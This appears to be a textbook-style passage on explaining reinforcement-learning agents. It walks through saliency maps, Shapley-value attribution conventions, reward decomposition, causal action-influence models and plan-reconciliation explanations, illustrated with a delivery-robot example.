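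## Feature attribution, from classifiers to agents

When a bank turns down a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know which facts about her counted, and how much. Feature attribution gives each part of a system's input, or feature, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers developed the main methods for classifiers and later applied them to agents. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an agent's action by the features of its state. Of these, 32 use saliency maps and 13 use SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Three use LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the agent's choices in situations close to the one being explained.

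### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that is brightest where the image mattered most to the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such maps for image classifiers. A classifier gives every possible label a score before it settles on one, and the map shows how sensitive a label's score is to each pixel:

*saliency of pixel i = |∂(score of the label) / ∂xᵢ|*

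This is the rate at which the score changes when pixel *xᵢ* changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the rate for every pixel.

Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a popular alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses the network's feature maps instead. These are grids of numbers inside the network, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM has three steps:

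1. Choose a late layer of the network and compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to each of its feature maps.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map, which gives that map a single weight.
3. Multiply the feature maps by their weights, add them up and set negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the label remains.

Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarser than a pixel-level map but usually more closely related to the label. To use Grad-CAM on an agent, researchers replace the label with an action.

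Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. If the robot's network treats all shades of red alike, making the floor slightly less red has no effect and the gradient is zero, even though a grey floor would reverse the decision. Perturbation methods make larger changes, hiding part of the image, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Hiding the robin in a photo should change the output of a classifier that detects robins, but hiding the sky should not.

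It is difficult to remove information from an image without adding any. Covering part of the image with a grey square adds the square's colour and edges. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant.

### Shapley values

Hiding one part at a time can also miss parts that duplicate each other. If a network can recognise a bus stop from either the sign or the shelter, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so one would have to hide both to see that they matter.

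Shapley values take all such combinations into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly among players. Let *F* be the set of players and *v(C)* what a group *C* would achieve without the others. The Shapley value of player *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]*

The sum runs over all groups *C* that do not include *i*, and *|C|* is the number of players in *C*. The last bracket is what *i* adds by joining *C*. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average amount the player adds over all possible joining orders.

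*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. Winning a vote takes a majority, which any two parties have together but none has alone. Whichever party joins second turns defeat into victory. Each party comes second in 2 of the 6 possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, and C has as much power as A or B.

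Shapley proved that no other division meets all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to *v(F) − v(∅)*, the difference between what all of them achieve and what happens with no players.
- Linearity: if two games are combined in a weighted sum, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
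- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.

To explain a classifier's prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the prediction as their joint result. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of the same name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed this in 2010. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee developed it into SHAP, which they also released as software.

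For example, suppose a bank's model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for the average applicant. Knowing only one applicant's income, it would predict 80%. Knowing only her debts, it would predict 40%, and knowing both, 60%. Then:

*φ(income) = ½ · [(0.8 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 0.4)] = 0.25*

*φ(debts) = ½ · [(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 0.8)] = −0.15*

Her income raised the prediction by 25 points and her debts lowered it by 15, which together account for the 10-point difference between her prediction and the average. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that nullity also has a useful meaning here, because a feature unconnected to the model's output gets a score of zero.

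However, a model that takes both numbers as input cannot run on income alone. Somebody has to decide what to put in place of the debts, and this decision can change the scores.

### Blurring the screen of a video game

Greydanus and colleagues adapted perturbation maps to agents that play Atari video games from the screen. Their network gives a score to each possible action, which it converts into probabilities, and also estimates the return it can expect. They made the maps as follows:

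1. Take the current frame *I* and a blurred copy *A*.
2. Blend the copy into the frame around a point *(i, j)*, with a mask *M* that is strongest at that point and fades with distance: *I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M*.
3. Run the network on *I′*, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
4. Compare the action scores *u* before and after: *S(i, j) = ½ · ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²*.
5. Repeat for other points, and colour the frame according to *S*.

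They tested every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels took 256 runs instead of 6,400. A second map used the squared change in the estimated return instead of the action scores.

Suppose an engineer does this with the delivery robot in one of the old buildings. Blurring a patch of red floor raises the network's estimate for the short corridor from −10 to −9. The estimate for the long corridor stays at −8, so the patch scores ½ · 1² = 0.5. Blurring a person in the crowd changes neither estimate and scores zero. The map would be bright on the floor and dark on the people, and the engineer could find the fault before the robot reached the new building.

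Greydanus and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. They trained agents to predict the moves of an expert agent, and gave some of them the answer in a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. Control agents saw random values there. All the agents scored at least as well as typical humans, and nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games, the maps differed clearly between agents that relied on the hints and agents that didn't. More of the 31 students surveyed identified the sounder agent after seeing the maps. This is good evidence that the method can find a cue when researchers know that the agent uses it.

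The maps also helped diagnose agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts, but the maps of several partly trained agents did not highlight the ghosts. So Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and found that the agents lost no points when a ghost caught them.

Explaining why an agent plays well is harder. In Pong, the agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent, and would not cope well with other opponents.

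A dark ball is weak evidence for this. The method blurs only the current frame, and the network's memory may still hold the ball's position from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the numbers stored there by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but they acknowledge that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. Changing the opponent would test their conclusion more directly.

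The formula for *S* has limits too. Because it squares the change, it shows that a region mattered but not which action the region favoured. *S* can even be high for a region that made no difference to the agent's choice, because blurring the region may raise the scores of all actions equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Testing what the maps seem to show

In a set of 90 papers, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 11 that cited saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims based on the maps. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental support.

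In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it. The agent went past without collecting the pellet. Other claims were too vague to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating three things separately: which objects are bright in the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the game and see whether the claim still holds. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims this way, using versions of two Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. They trained their own agents and made three types of map, based on gradients, on blurring and on hiding whole objects.

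In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind the bricks and score quickly. Greydanus and colleagues had seen the tunnel area light up in their maps and stay bright until the tunnel was finished, and many people believe that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and found that the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and they tried mirroring the whole scene. The original pattern did not reappear in either case. Because the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, a bright tunnel in one place is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general, though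 it may still sometimes aim at one.

**The score in Amidar.** In this game, the player moves along a network of passages and avoids enemies. The score on the screen was often as bright in the maps as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent had learned that a rising score means reward, or perhaps it used the score to look up its next move, since the game runs the same way each time. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran each version 50 times. For each, they calculated how closely the change in the agent's reward went together with the change in the score's brightness:

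| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, maps that hide objects |
|---|---|
| Reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replace it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Start at 3,000 and count down | 0.119 |
| Freeze it at one number | 0.041 |

The agents played worse, to different degrees, and often died early, but the score's brightness followed almost the same course as before. Even at the highest correlation, brightness accounts for less than 8% of the variation in reward (0.274² ≈ 0.075). For the maps based on blurring, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02. The main text of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes three of the four correlations in the table as statistically insignificant, but according to the p-values in its appendix, three are significant. This discrepancy hardly affects the argument, because with thousands of data points even a very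 weak correlation can be significant.

The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agents' play, since changing it made them play worse. But the maps could not show how the score affected play, and they looked much the same whether an agent was playing well or badly.

**Enemies in Amidar.** Atrey and colleagues watched the maps and got the impression that enemies became brighter as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies. They measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames and concluded that the two were unrelated, but their figures are a little less clear. In the maps that hide objects, two of the five enemies showed weak but highly significant correlations, in opposite directions. In the maps based on blurring, all five were somewhat brighter when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when Atrey and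 colleagues intervened to move the enemies, the relationship nearly vanished in both types of map. Something else that varied during normal play probably produced the correlations.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. Their experiments show that a convincing reading of a map can fail when tested, but they cover only three claims about two games, so they do not show how often such claims are wrong. The hint pixels are consistent with these findings, because finding them only required the maps to show where the important pixels were. The claims that failed were about what the important pixels meant to the agent.

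### Changing pixels and changing the game

A game renders its image from its state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick, and the network computes action scores from that image. A saliency method changes only the image. In Woodward's terms, blurring the ball intervenes on the pixels, while moving the ball in the game state intervenes on the game, and the two interventions support explanations of different things.

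Blurring part of an image may produce one that could never appear in the game. The network was not trained on such images, so its response to them may be weak evidence of how it plays. The same pixels can also represent several things, and blurring removes them all at once. A tunnel, for example, is also a gap, an edge and a place on the left of the screen. Moving the tunnel instead separates its shape from its location.

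Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels but leaves the state as it was. Blurring usually belongs here.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under study, as when researchers mirror the screen and the tunnel is still a tunnel.
- A fat-hand change alters the state and also affects something that the test was meant to keep fixed.

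An engineer who wants to know whether the robot responds to floor colour could blur the floor in the camera image, which is a distortion. She could instead change the building by laying a grey mat, which would leave the crowd alone. Closing the corridor for a day to repaint the floor would be a fat-hand change because it would also remove the crowd, so she could not tell whether the colour or the crowd had made the difference.

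The mat also stays in every frame until the robot has passed it, whereas a blur affects only one frame. The two can therefore have quite different effects on an agent with a memory.

Editing pixels is sometimes as good as changing the environment itself. Atrey and colleagues note that they could have produced each of their Breakout scenes by editing the image. If an engineer recoloured the whole floor realistically in every frame, her test would be nearly as good as one using the mat. A good edit produces an image that matches a state that could occur and differs from the original only in the feature she is asking about.

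### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many researchers have applied SHAP to agents, such as traffic-light controllers. Beechey and colleagues found that such work often left unclear what the scores explained. They illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, so the car turns right. The route to the left is equally long, so the sign affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels.

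Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that attribution can explain, each with its own definition of *v(C)*, where *C* is the set of features that are known:

- Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. Here *v(C)* is the probability that the agent takes the action if it knows only the features in *C*.
- An outcome is what results, such as the return. Here *v(C)* is the expected return if the agent knows only the features in *C* whenever it is in this state, but knows everything in all other states.
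- A prediction is an estimate of the outcome. Here *v(C)* is the estimate that someone would make from the features in *C*, while the agent itself still knows all of them.

In their example, every turn costs the car 1 point and arriving earns it 10. It is worth 8 points to be at the first junction, whichever way the car turns. At the second junction, the sign points left and says 2 miles. Turning left earns 9 points, and turning right takes the car off the map and costs 1. The car meets only these two signs, so either the direction or the distance is enough to recognise a junction, and the two features get equal scores:

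| Contribution of each feature | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| To the probability of the turn it made | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| To its return | 0 | 2.5 |
| To the predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The −0.25 measures a change in the predicted return, so it can be negative even though the first sign doesn't reduce the return itself. Someone who doesn't know which junction the car is at would predict a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing the first sign lowers this prediction to 8, and the direction and the distance each account for half of the 0.5 drop.

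A feature can also contribute to a prediction without affecting behaviour or outcome. An earlier paper by the same group, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), describes a small grid in which the best move is always north. Two squares are worth 8 points and two are worth 9. Knowing which row it is in doesn't change what the agent does or earns, but in a square worth 8 points the row has a score of −0.5, because knowing it lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8.

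Conversely, a feature can affect the outcome without contributing to the agent's estimated return. If an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw, so its estimated return is always zero and every square contributes zero to it. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent must respond to them by blocking or it will lose, so those two squares get the highest outcome scores.

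Applying Shapley values to a value estimate explains neither the agent's behaviour nor the outcome, because the estimate assumes that the agent will continue to act with full information. Hiding a feature from the estimate changes the prediction, but it does not show what the agent would have done without that feature or how the outcome would have changed.

The delivery robot shows how much this matters. Suppose half the junctions in its old buildings had a red floor and a crowd, and the other half had a grey floor and no crowd. Suppose also that the robot would take each corridor half the time if it didn't know the floor's colour.

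When the floor is red, knowing its colour raises the probability that the agent takes the long corridor from 0.5 to 1. If there is a crowd, knowing the colour also raises the expected return from −9, the average of −8 and −10, to −8. If the corridor is empty, as in the new building, it lowers the expected return from −6, the average of −8 and −4, to −8. The network estimates its return as −8 at red floors and −4 at grey ones, which averages −6, so a red floor lowers the estimate by 2 whether or not there is a crowd.

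| Contribution of the floor's colour | Red floor, crowd | Red floor, no crowd |
|---|---|---|
| To the probability of the long corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To the return | 1 | −2 |
| To the network's estimate of its return | −2 | −2 |

Only the outcome scores differ between the old buildings, where the floor colour helped the robot, and the building where it did harm. An engineer who applied SHAP to the value estimate would get −2 in both cases and might conclude that the robot would have done better in the old buildings without seeing the floor, when in fact it would have done worse.

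### What to put in place of a missing feature

These calculations could leave out the crowd because the network uses only the floor, but in practice nobody knows in advance which features a network uses. Calculating Shapley values for both features requires specifying what the robot would do if it had information about the crowd but not the floor. There are two common conventions for specifying this.

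The marginal convention fills in the missing feature independently of the known ones. It draws a floor colour at random from all the robot's past states, half of which had a red floor, so the probability of the long corridor is 0.5. The conditional convention draws only from past states that match the known features. Every crowded corridor in the past had a red floor, so the probability is 1.

| What is known at a red, crowded junction | Marginal | Conditional |
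|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Floor only | 1 | 1 |
| Crowd only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal convention gives all the credit to the floor:

*φ(floor) = ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5*

*φ(crowd) = ½ · [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0*

The conditional convention divides it equally:

*φ(floor) = ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25*

*φ(crowd) = ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25*

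Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms, which apply to a game once *v* is fixed and do not determine the choice of *v*. Even the nullity axiom does not settle that choice, because under the conditional convention the crowd contributes when nothing else is known, so it is not a null player although the network never uses it.

The conditional scores become stranger in the new building, where the floor is red and nobody is there. In the robot's past states, an empty corridor implies a grey floor. If one still uses those states, the probability of the long corridor given only that the corridor is empty is 0, so the floor gets 0.75 and the emptiness gets −0.25. The network did not respond to the emptiness at all, but an engineer might take these scores to mean that it took the empty corridor into account and gave it too little weight.

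Researchers disagree about which convention is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal one. They rely on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. What a model does without a feature is a question about how the model responds to its inputs, so they think one should set the known features and let the others vary as they usually do.

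They also noticed that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with the conditional convention but used marginal averages as an approximation in their software. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and that people who tried to "improve" the software therefore made it worse. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional scores are very sensitive to gaps in the data and can be counterintuitive.

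*shapr* favors the conditional convention instead. Marginal averages run the model on implausible combinations of features that were absent from its training data, where its output has little practical relevance, and the scores can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional convention as standard, but acknowledges that the required probabilities are usually unknown and have to be estimated.

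Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional convention for agents too, arguing that an agent's response to an impossible state means nothing. The main advantage of marginal scores is that they are guaranteed to be zero for features the policy does not use. Beechey and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, because most networks use every feature to some degree.

The objection about implausible inputs is strong when a combination is impossible, such as a game of Breakout with no ball. It is weaker for a red floor in an empty corridor, which never occurred in training but did occur in the new building. Anyone who wants to predict how an agent will behave in a new place most needs to test combinations that were missing from its training.

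The choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on what someone wants to know. An engineer who asks what the network responds to needs the marginal scores, since 0.5 and 0 match what she would find with a grey mat. A manager considering clearing the corridor also needs them, because the conditional score of 0.25 for the crowd would wrongly suggest that clearing it might help.

A guard on a balcony who can see the crowd but not the floor wants to know instead how well the crowd predicts the robot's turn. In the old buildings, it predicts the turn perfectly, and the conditional scores reflect this. They describe the information each feature carries about the action, whether or not the network uses that feature.

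A third answer is possible if someone knows why red floors and crowds occur together. Suppose the owners of the old buildings painted busy corridors red as a warning. Crowds then cause red floors, and so affect the robot indirectly. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures each feature's total effect and divides it into a direct and an indirect part. This method would again give the floor and the crowd 0.25 each, but the crowd's share would be entirely indirect. If the two had occurred together by coincidence, the crowd would get nothing.

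*Asymmetric Shapley values* instead counts only joining orders in which causes come before their effects. Combined with the conditional convention, this rule puts the crowd first and gives it the full 0.5, leaving 0 for the floor. That result could interest someone studying how the crowd came to influence the robot's route, but it would badly mislead an engineer looking for the fault in the network.

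### From single decisions to whole runs

Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computing, because the number of groups of features doubles with each additional feature. Beechey and colleagues calculated them for a version of the puzzle Minesweeper with 16 squares, which has 65,536 groups and about 175,000 states. They describe this as close to the limit of what is feasible. For larger problems, researchers have to estimate the values from samples.

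Exact scores can still be hard to interpret. In the Minesweeper example, one square had by far the highest outcome score, and people who inspected it could see why, since it held the only clue that pinpointed the second mine. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues also explained why the car's vertical position mattered more than its horizontal one in a taxi game, but they later found that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. Their explanation had sounded reasonable because it considered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages. They warn that the scores do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people should test any explanation they base on them.

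Some action scores are also meaningless because they average numbers that only label actions. Suppose an agent outputs a corridor number, choosing corridor 1 in half of the matching states and corridor 3 in the other half. The average is corridor 2, which it never takes. Beechey and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the probability of each action instead of its number.

Beechey and colleagues proved that, under the conditional convention, each feature's contribution to the probability of an action averages to exactly zero over all the states an agent visits. These averages therefore cannot describe the agent's behaviour in general. For example, a red floor contributes 0.25 to the probability that the robot takes the long corridor, a grey floor contributes −0.25, and the robot meets them equally often. Contributions to predictions also average to zero, because both kinds of score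 measure differences from an average.

Outcome scores do not have to cancel out. Another way to get a general result is to hide a feature in every state and measure how much return the agent loses. In one small grid, the horizontal position contributed 1.43 points by this measure and the vertical position contributed 0.64.

These averages cannot explain why one particular delivery of twenty turns arrived late. Outcome scores for the individual turns come closer to explaining it. If the floor's colour has a score of −2 at the seventh turn, responding to it there left the robot 2 points worse off than choosing without knowing the colour. But a turn can lose time without receiving a negative score, because each score is measured against an uninformed choice, not the best one available. The owner would also need a model of the building or many reruns to calculate the scores.

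## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

The robot's owner asks why it took the long corridor rather than the short one. Her question names the alternative, which Miller found that most everyday why-questions leave unspoken. If the robot chooses by Q-values, a short answer is available:

*Q(long) − Q(short) = −8 − (−10) = +2*

The network rated the long corridor 2 points higher, but the owner can't tell from this number whether that corridor is quicker, quieter or safer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to describe the expected consequences themselves. Saulières finds that such works more often describe the states an action should lead to (16 works) than the rewards (10).

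### Splitting the reward into parts

A reward function usually adds up several things that its designers care about. The software agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, for example, received a reward with more than ten parts. Standard training gives the agent only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate:

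1. The designers divide the reward into kinds that mean something to people, so that *R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)*, where *c* stands for the kind.
2. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind. *Q_c(s, a)* is the return it can expect if only rewards of kind *c* count.
3. The agent adds these up for each action and takes the action with the highest total.
4. To explain why it took *a₁* rather than *a₂*, one subtracts kind by kind: *Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)*.

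The delivery robot has two kinds of reward, the cost of its steps and the cost of collisions:

| Kind of reward | Long corridor | Short corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Safety | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | −8 | −10 | +2 |

The long corridor loses 4 points on time and gains 6 on safety. The owner can now see the trade-off and judge whether she agrees with it. The long corridor would still score higher unless the weight on safety fell by a third or more, which would reduce the 6-point gain to 4 or less.

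With ten kinds of reward, a full list of differences is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a two-part minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). Let *d* be the sum of the chosen action's disadvantages, ignoring their minus signs. The positive part, *MSX⁺*, is the smallest set of advantages that add up to more than *d*. Let *v* be the sum of that set without its smallest advantage. The negative part, *MSX⁻*, is the smallest set of disadvantages that add up to more than *v*, which shows why every advantage in *MSX⁺* was needed.

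For the robot, *d* is 4, so safety (+6) is enough for the positive part. Without it nothing remains, so *v* is 0 and time (−4) makes up the negative part. Nothing has been saved, because both kinds of reward appear. Suppose, however, that the designers had written a longer list, and the differences were safety +6, courtesy +3, noise +0.5, time −4, battery −3 and wear −0.5. The total is still +2. Then:

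*d = 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5*

*MSX⁺ = {safety, courtesy}, because 6 < 7.5 but 6 + 3 > 7.5*

*v = 9 − 3 = 6*

*MSX⁻ = {time, battery}, because 4 < 6 but 4 + 3 > 6*

The owner hears that safety and courtesy together outweighed all the reasons against the long corridor, and that safety alone would not have outweighed the time and battery use. The explanation leaves out noise and wear.

### Learning the parts correctly

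The Q-value of each part depends on what the agent does later, so the Q-values of all the parts have to be based on the same later actions. Some training methods break this rule. HRA, for example, calculates each part's Q-value as if the agent will later do whatever is best for that part alone. Just before the junction, the robot's Q-value for time is −4, based on taking the short corridor, and its Q-value for safety is 0, based on taking the long one. These add up to −4, but the best available route scores −8. If a side door offered a route scoring −6, the robot would reject it because it expects −4 from the junction, which no route can achieve.

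Juozapaitis and colleagues observed something similar in a small grid world with gold, cliffs and a treasure that ended the game. An agent trained with HRA stopped right below the treasure and kept moving into a wall. Its estimate for gold was based on going back for the gold, while its estimate for treasure was based on still collecting the treasure. Taking the treasure at once would have ended the game before the agent could collect the gold.

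SARSA, another common method, learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. If the robot picks a corridor at random on a tenth of its training trips, it enters the short one on 5% of all training trips. Its safety estimate just before the junction is therefore 0.05 × (−6) = −0.3, although the trained robot never enters the short corridor when it is crowded.

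The method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, drQ, first finds the action *a⁺* with the highest total in the next state, and then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take it:

*Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α·(r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a))*

Before the junction, this gives the correct values, −8 for time and 0 for safety. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part converges to its correct value if the agent stores a separate number for every state and action and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but a network trained this way in the grid world also came very close to the correct values.

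The separate values were useful for finding faults. In a simulated moon landing, designers usually add "shaping" rewards, extra points for things like slowing down, to guide the agent during training. Near the landing pad, the successful agents' decisions depended almost entirely on these extra points and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. In the agent trained with HRA, some penalties had large positive estimates, even though a penalty can only subtract points. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimisation program, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. The error was visible from the sign alone, without knowing the correct estimate, but a single total would have hidden it.

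Splitting the reward by kind still doesn't show when each reward is expected or how likely it is. The short corridor's −10 combines four certain losses of 1 point with a 30% chance of losing 20. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, argue that Q-values and similar estimates hide this detail, and instead explain an action by the sequence of outcomes to expect. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* likewise breaks an estimate down by when the agent is expected to receive each reward.

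### Following an action to its effects

Reward differences show what an action should gain but not how the action leads to the gain. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, fill this in with what they call an action influence model, which extends the causal models of Halpern and Pearl by attaching an action to each causal link. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players put up buildings, raise an army and destroy the opponent's. The agent has four actions, and nine variables describe its situation. The method works as follows:

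1. The researchers draw a graph by hand, with arrows showing which variables affect which others and under which action. Supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, for example, but only when the agent trains soldiers. The arrows end at the variables that earn reward, which here are the enemy units and buildings destroyed.
2. While the agent trains, a regression program estimates an equation for each effect, using the recorded steps in which the agent took the relevant action.
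3. To answer "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the immediate effect and the last step before the reward, and leaves out what lies between.
4. To answer "why not that action?", it uses the equations to simulate a situation in which the other action would have been the best choice. It then compares the two chains and reports only the variables that differ.

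Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and builds another depot. A player asks why it did not build barracks. In the simulated situation where barracks would be best, there are three depots instead of one, and everything else that matters is the same. So the answer is that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues checked whether their equations could predict the agent's next action. Linear equations predicted it correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, between 68% and 84% of the time in four standard test problems, and 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot. The method cannot handle the robot's continuous movements well.

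Good predictions are encouraging, but the equations describe how the game responds to actions, not how the network chooses them. The hand-drawn graph also limits which reasons can appear in an explanation. An engineer might draw a graph for the delivery robot in which people in a corridor cause collisions and collisions reduce the robot's score. In the new building, her equations would predict no collisions in the empty corridor, so the model would wrongly predict that the robot goes straight through. She could at least see from this error that something was wrong with the model. If she had instead drawn an arrow from floor colour to collisions, the equations would have reflected the coincidence in the old buildings. The model would then correctly predict the detour but explain it by collisions that could not happen.

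### Correcting the user's picture of the task

An action can also seem strange because the person watching misunderstands the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that an explanation should then correct her misunderstanding. They wrote for planning systems, which use a model to work out a whole sequence of actions in advance. The model explicitly lists the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The person has her own model, which may differ from the system's.

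Let *π* be the plan that is cheapest according to the system's model, and *M* the person's model after some corrections. The corrections form a complete explanation if *π* is now the cheapest plan in *M* too:

*C(π, M) = the lowest cost of any plan in M*

The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is called the minimally complete explanation. A program can find it by trying single corrections to the person's model, then pairs, and so on, until the plan is the best one under the corrected model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book, still defines an explanation in essentially this way.

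Suppose the robot's owner knows the length of both corridors and the penalty for a collision, but thinks the short corridor is empty. She expects the robot to lose 4 points on the short route and 8 on the long one. If she is told that there is a crowd in the short corridor, she will expect a loss of 10 points on that route, so the long one becomes the best. She may be wrong about other things, such as the robot's top speed on the stairs, but the explanation doesn't need to correct them. This explanation is contrastive in a strong sense, because it shows that the plan is better than every alternative, not just the one she had in mind.

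A minimal explanation can stop working when the person who received it learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Someone who wonders why the robot tucks its arm only needs to be told that moving requires a tucked arm. But if she later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that no further true information can undo.

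The search was tested on standard planning problems. In a block-stacking task where the two models differed in 10 places, 2 or 3 corrections were enough. But finding them can be slow. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in 3 places and almost two hours when they differed in 10.

The method assumes that the system knows the person's model and that she can work out the best plan once her model is right. Neither assumption is realistic for a delivery of twenty turns. There can also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. The method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids guessing what the person believes. It treats her question as a constraint, such as "the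 robot must use the short corridor", and has the planner find the best plan that obeys it, so that she can compare that plan with the original.

A more basic limitation is that the corrections have to agree with the system's model, which may be wrong. If the delivery robot were a planner whose model included the rule that red floors mean crowds, it would tell the owner that the empty corridor was crowded. Her model would then match the robot's, and both would be wrong. The robot's actual network contains no list of facts, so somebody would first have to write one, and might well write "crowd" where the network responds to red.

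*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes RARE, a system by Tabrez and colleagues that helps correct a person's misunderstanding of what earns points in a task shared with a robot.

### Counterfactual explanations of classifiers

Another approach is to explain a decision by what would have had to be different for the result to change, without referring to the system's predictions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that gives the result, the values of certain variables that led to it, and other values that would have led to a different result with everything else unchanged. For example, a bank could explain that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have granted it if her income had been £45,000.

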